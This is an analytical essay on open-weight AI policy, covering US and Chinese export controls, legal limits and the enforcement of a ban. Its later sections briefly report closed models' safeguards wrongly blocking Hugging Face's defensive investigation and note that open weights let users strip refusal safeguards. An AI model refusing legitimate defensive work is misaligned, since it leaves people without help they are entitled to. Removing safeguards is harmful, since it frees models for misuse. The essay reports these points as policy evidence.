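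At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that the new testing framework would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are also exempt. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has instead proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a large say over safety reviews.

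The government loses little by exempting Chinese models, since the framework is voluntary and Moonshot was unlikely to submit K3 to an American agency. The exemption for American models is harder to defend. Testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can repair or recall afterwards, yet the framework provides tests only for hosted models. The reason is probably political, since officials want American open models to compete with Chinese ones and even a voluntary test could delay them.

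### China's draft export controls

China had its own reasons for encouraging open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China cannot match American spending on hardware, so its companies publish models and let developers around the world improve them. This partly offsets US chip controls. However, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that by July 2026 Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict model exports.

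On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export the weights or private technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a public leaderboard for performance, usage, safety or some similar measure.

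No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold. Four, including K3, exceed the second. A developer could avoid the second by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion weights, but the third is so broad that it could apply to almost any successful model. The draft would also ban some exports outright. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville lists among these models with powerful hacking abilities and models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data.

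The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, because anyone who downloads a model can study its design.

The draft exempts weights that are already public, including K3's, which nobody can take back, but it could affect K3's successor. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI, and Colville thinks the key question is whether these will be simple paperwork or a new means of control. China will have a register of releases if officials must approve every complete application, but it will be able to block releases if they can refuse or delay approval. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*,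 interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, sees the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models.

Exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, so that part of the draft took effect immediately. The registration form has questions about the technology's secrecy grade and about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The rest of the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. Companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules are final.

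The two governments' policies are nearly opposite. In June the United States stopped foreigners from using two hosted models, and in August it chose not to restrict published weights. China would require a licence for weights, but access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would stay free, Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. China's approach suits open weights better because it applies before publication, after which a government can no longer keep the files from spreading.

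### What American law could reach

US export rules exempt "published" technology, meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. BIS applied this exemption to model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, writing that the economic and social benefits of leaving them unrestricted "currently outweigh the risks", as *The Open Weight Paradox* records. K3 probably counts as published, because its licence lets anyone redistribute it.

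BIS could narrow the exclusion. The word "currently" left room for that, and President Clinton's 1996 order denied encryption software the exemption given to other publicly available software. A new rule could likewise treat posting a model's weights as an export and require a licence first. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export law was built around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. The government's legal theory is therefore clearest for open-weight models, which it is least able to withdraw after release, provided it acts before anyone publishes the weights.

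Khawam (2026) takes the same view of timing in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right points. An American licence requirement for publication would cover OpenAI or Meta, but not Moonshot, which published K3 from China.

The government could instead restrict the use of a foreign model inside the United States. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign communications technology to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order might stop American firms from selling products built on K3. Unlike Kaspersky's software, though, a downloaded model doesn't need regular updates from the company that made it.

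Any of these rules could face a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The court in *Bernstein* protected source code because programmers write it for one another to read. Nobody writes weights by hand, and a list of 2.8 trillion numbers conveys no idea to a reader. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and build on them, which resembles the exchange of ideas the judges wanted to protect. Americans may also have some right to receive foreign material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who requested it.

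Vagle wants any licensing system for weights to include First Amendment protections, however the courts rule. A statute that resolved Judge Fletcher's objections to encryption licensing would be easier to defend than the private letter Anthropic received in June.

### A ban at four stages

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer changes as the model files move from the developer to the user.

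| Stage | Whom a government could order | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer | Developers in other countries |
| Hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks, existing copies |
| Cloud providers | Companies that rent out chips or sell access to the model | Foreign providers, customers who conceal what they run |
| Private computers | Owners of enough chips | Nearly anyone with a small model |

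A ban on publishing model weights is most effective before release, because only a few organisations can train a model like K3, officials can identify them by their compute, and each has staff and assets to lose. But the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese. National Law Review reports that Chinese models account for about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. A ban by the United States alone would mainly remove the American alternatives.

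Hosting sites could take K3 down within hours, and many casual users would not look for it elsewhere. But K3's description also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site beyond the reach of an American order. Takedown notices failed to contain Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Meta had given the model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody put the weights on a public file-sharing network, and copies kept circulating despite the notices.

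K3's size makes it easier for the government to restrict the model at the cloud stage. Few people own sixteen H200s, so most users have to rent them or pay a company that runs the model. A state could order large providers not to offer K3, and they would probably obey. Finding a customer who loads the files privately is harder, because the provider would have to inspect customers' data, and a user can rename an altered model or encrypt it. As with the 40-bit encryption rule, the restriction would affect ordinary businesses most.

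Enforcement would be hardest on private computers. A company, a university or a wealthy criminal group could afford sixteen H200s, and officials would have as much trouble finding them as they would finding the unregistered 16-chip machines under MIRI's draft treaty. Most open models are much smaller than K3 and run on a single chip. Enforcing a ban on those models would require the police to search ordinary people's computers for the files.

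K3's size offers only temporary protection, because other developers can use its answers to train smaller models, as DeepSeek did with R1's. Each such improvement lets more people run models with similar abilities at home. A restriction on cloud companies would therefore achieve more in K3's first year than in its third.

### Weighing openness against limits

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS. This shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them, but not that everyone needs one, since Anthropic already gives selected defenders a less restricted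 model. However, Hugging Face needed help immediately, and a small company may never be selected for that access.

Amodei's doubt is strongest where defenders have no quick remedy. Programmers can quickly fix a software flaw found with an open model, but laboratories can't produce a vaccine that fast, so an argument based on cybersecurity doesn't justify publishing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

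Openness also allows scrutiny. Arditi's team could trace refusal to one direction because they had the weights, and such work improves understanding of closed models too. Scrutiny of K3 is limited because Moonshot did not disclose what data it used, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page. Finding a fault in an open-weight model also helps less than finding one in ordinary open software. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* says that community review usually makes that software safer, while open weights let users remove the protections.

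The evidence on competition is mixed. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, so open weights let many developers build products on models they could not have trained themselves. DeepSeek's R1 also undercut American prices. K3 did not, since Moonshot charges $3 for a million tokens of input and $15 for a million of output, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer decide who leads in AI, because open releases have spread innovation around the world. That may be right about products and adapted models, but leading at the frontier still requires the chips those controls restrict.

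For other countries, sovereignty may be the most persuasive argument for open-weight models. At a G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that Washington could "turn off" American AI from one day to the next, as had just happened with Fable. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of K3, but that copy will become outdated. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a country relying on Chinese models for the next version has exchanged one foreign supplier for another, and China's draft makes that a practical concern.

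The main argument for limits is that a government can end a delay but cannot take back a release. This favours caution only if serious harm is a real prospect, and there is little public evidence on that. Mindgard's test shows what a model will write, but not that anyone has carried out an attack they could not have managed before. Supporters of openness can point to the early fears about GPT-2. However, K3 is far more capable, and Anthropic's discovery of suspicious biological work suggests that some people are already trying to do harm.

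*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course: deciding how open each model should be through a rigorous risk assessment. A developer might first give a new model to outside testers, then offer it as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. Defenders could also use the hosted version to fix software before attackers got a copy they could run unobserved. The tests would have to cover versions with the safeguards removed, because some users will run them.

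Such a scheme needs the cooperation of every country whose companies can train a model near the frontier, which at present mainly means the United States and China. Neither country requires this kind of assessment before a model is published. The American framework leaves out open models. China's draft, if adopted, would give officials a licensing procedure, and they could add an assessment to it.
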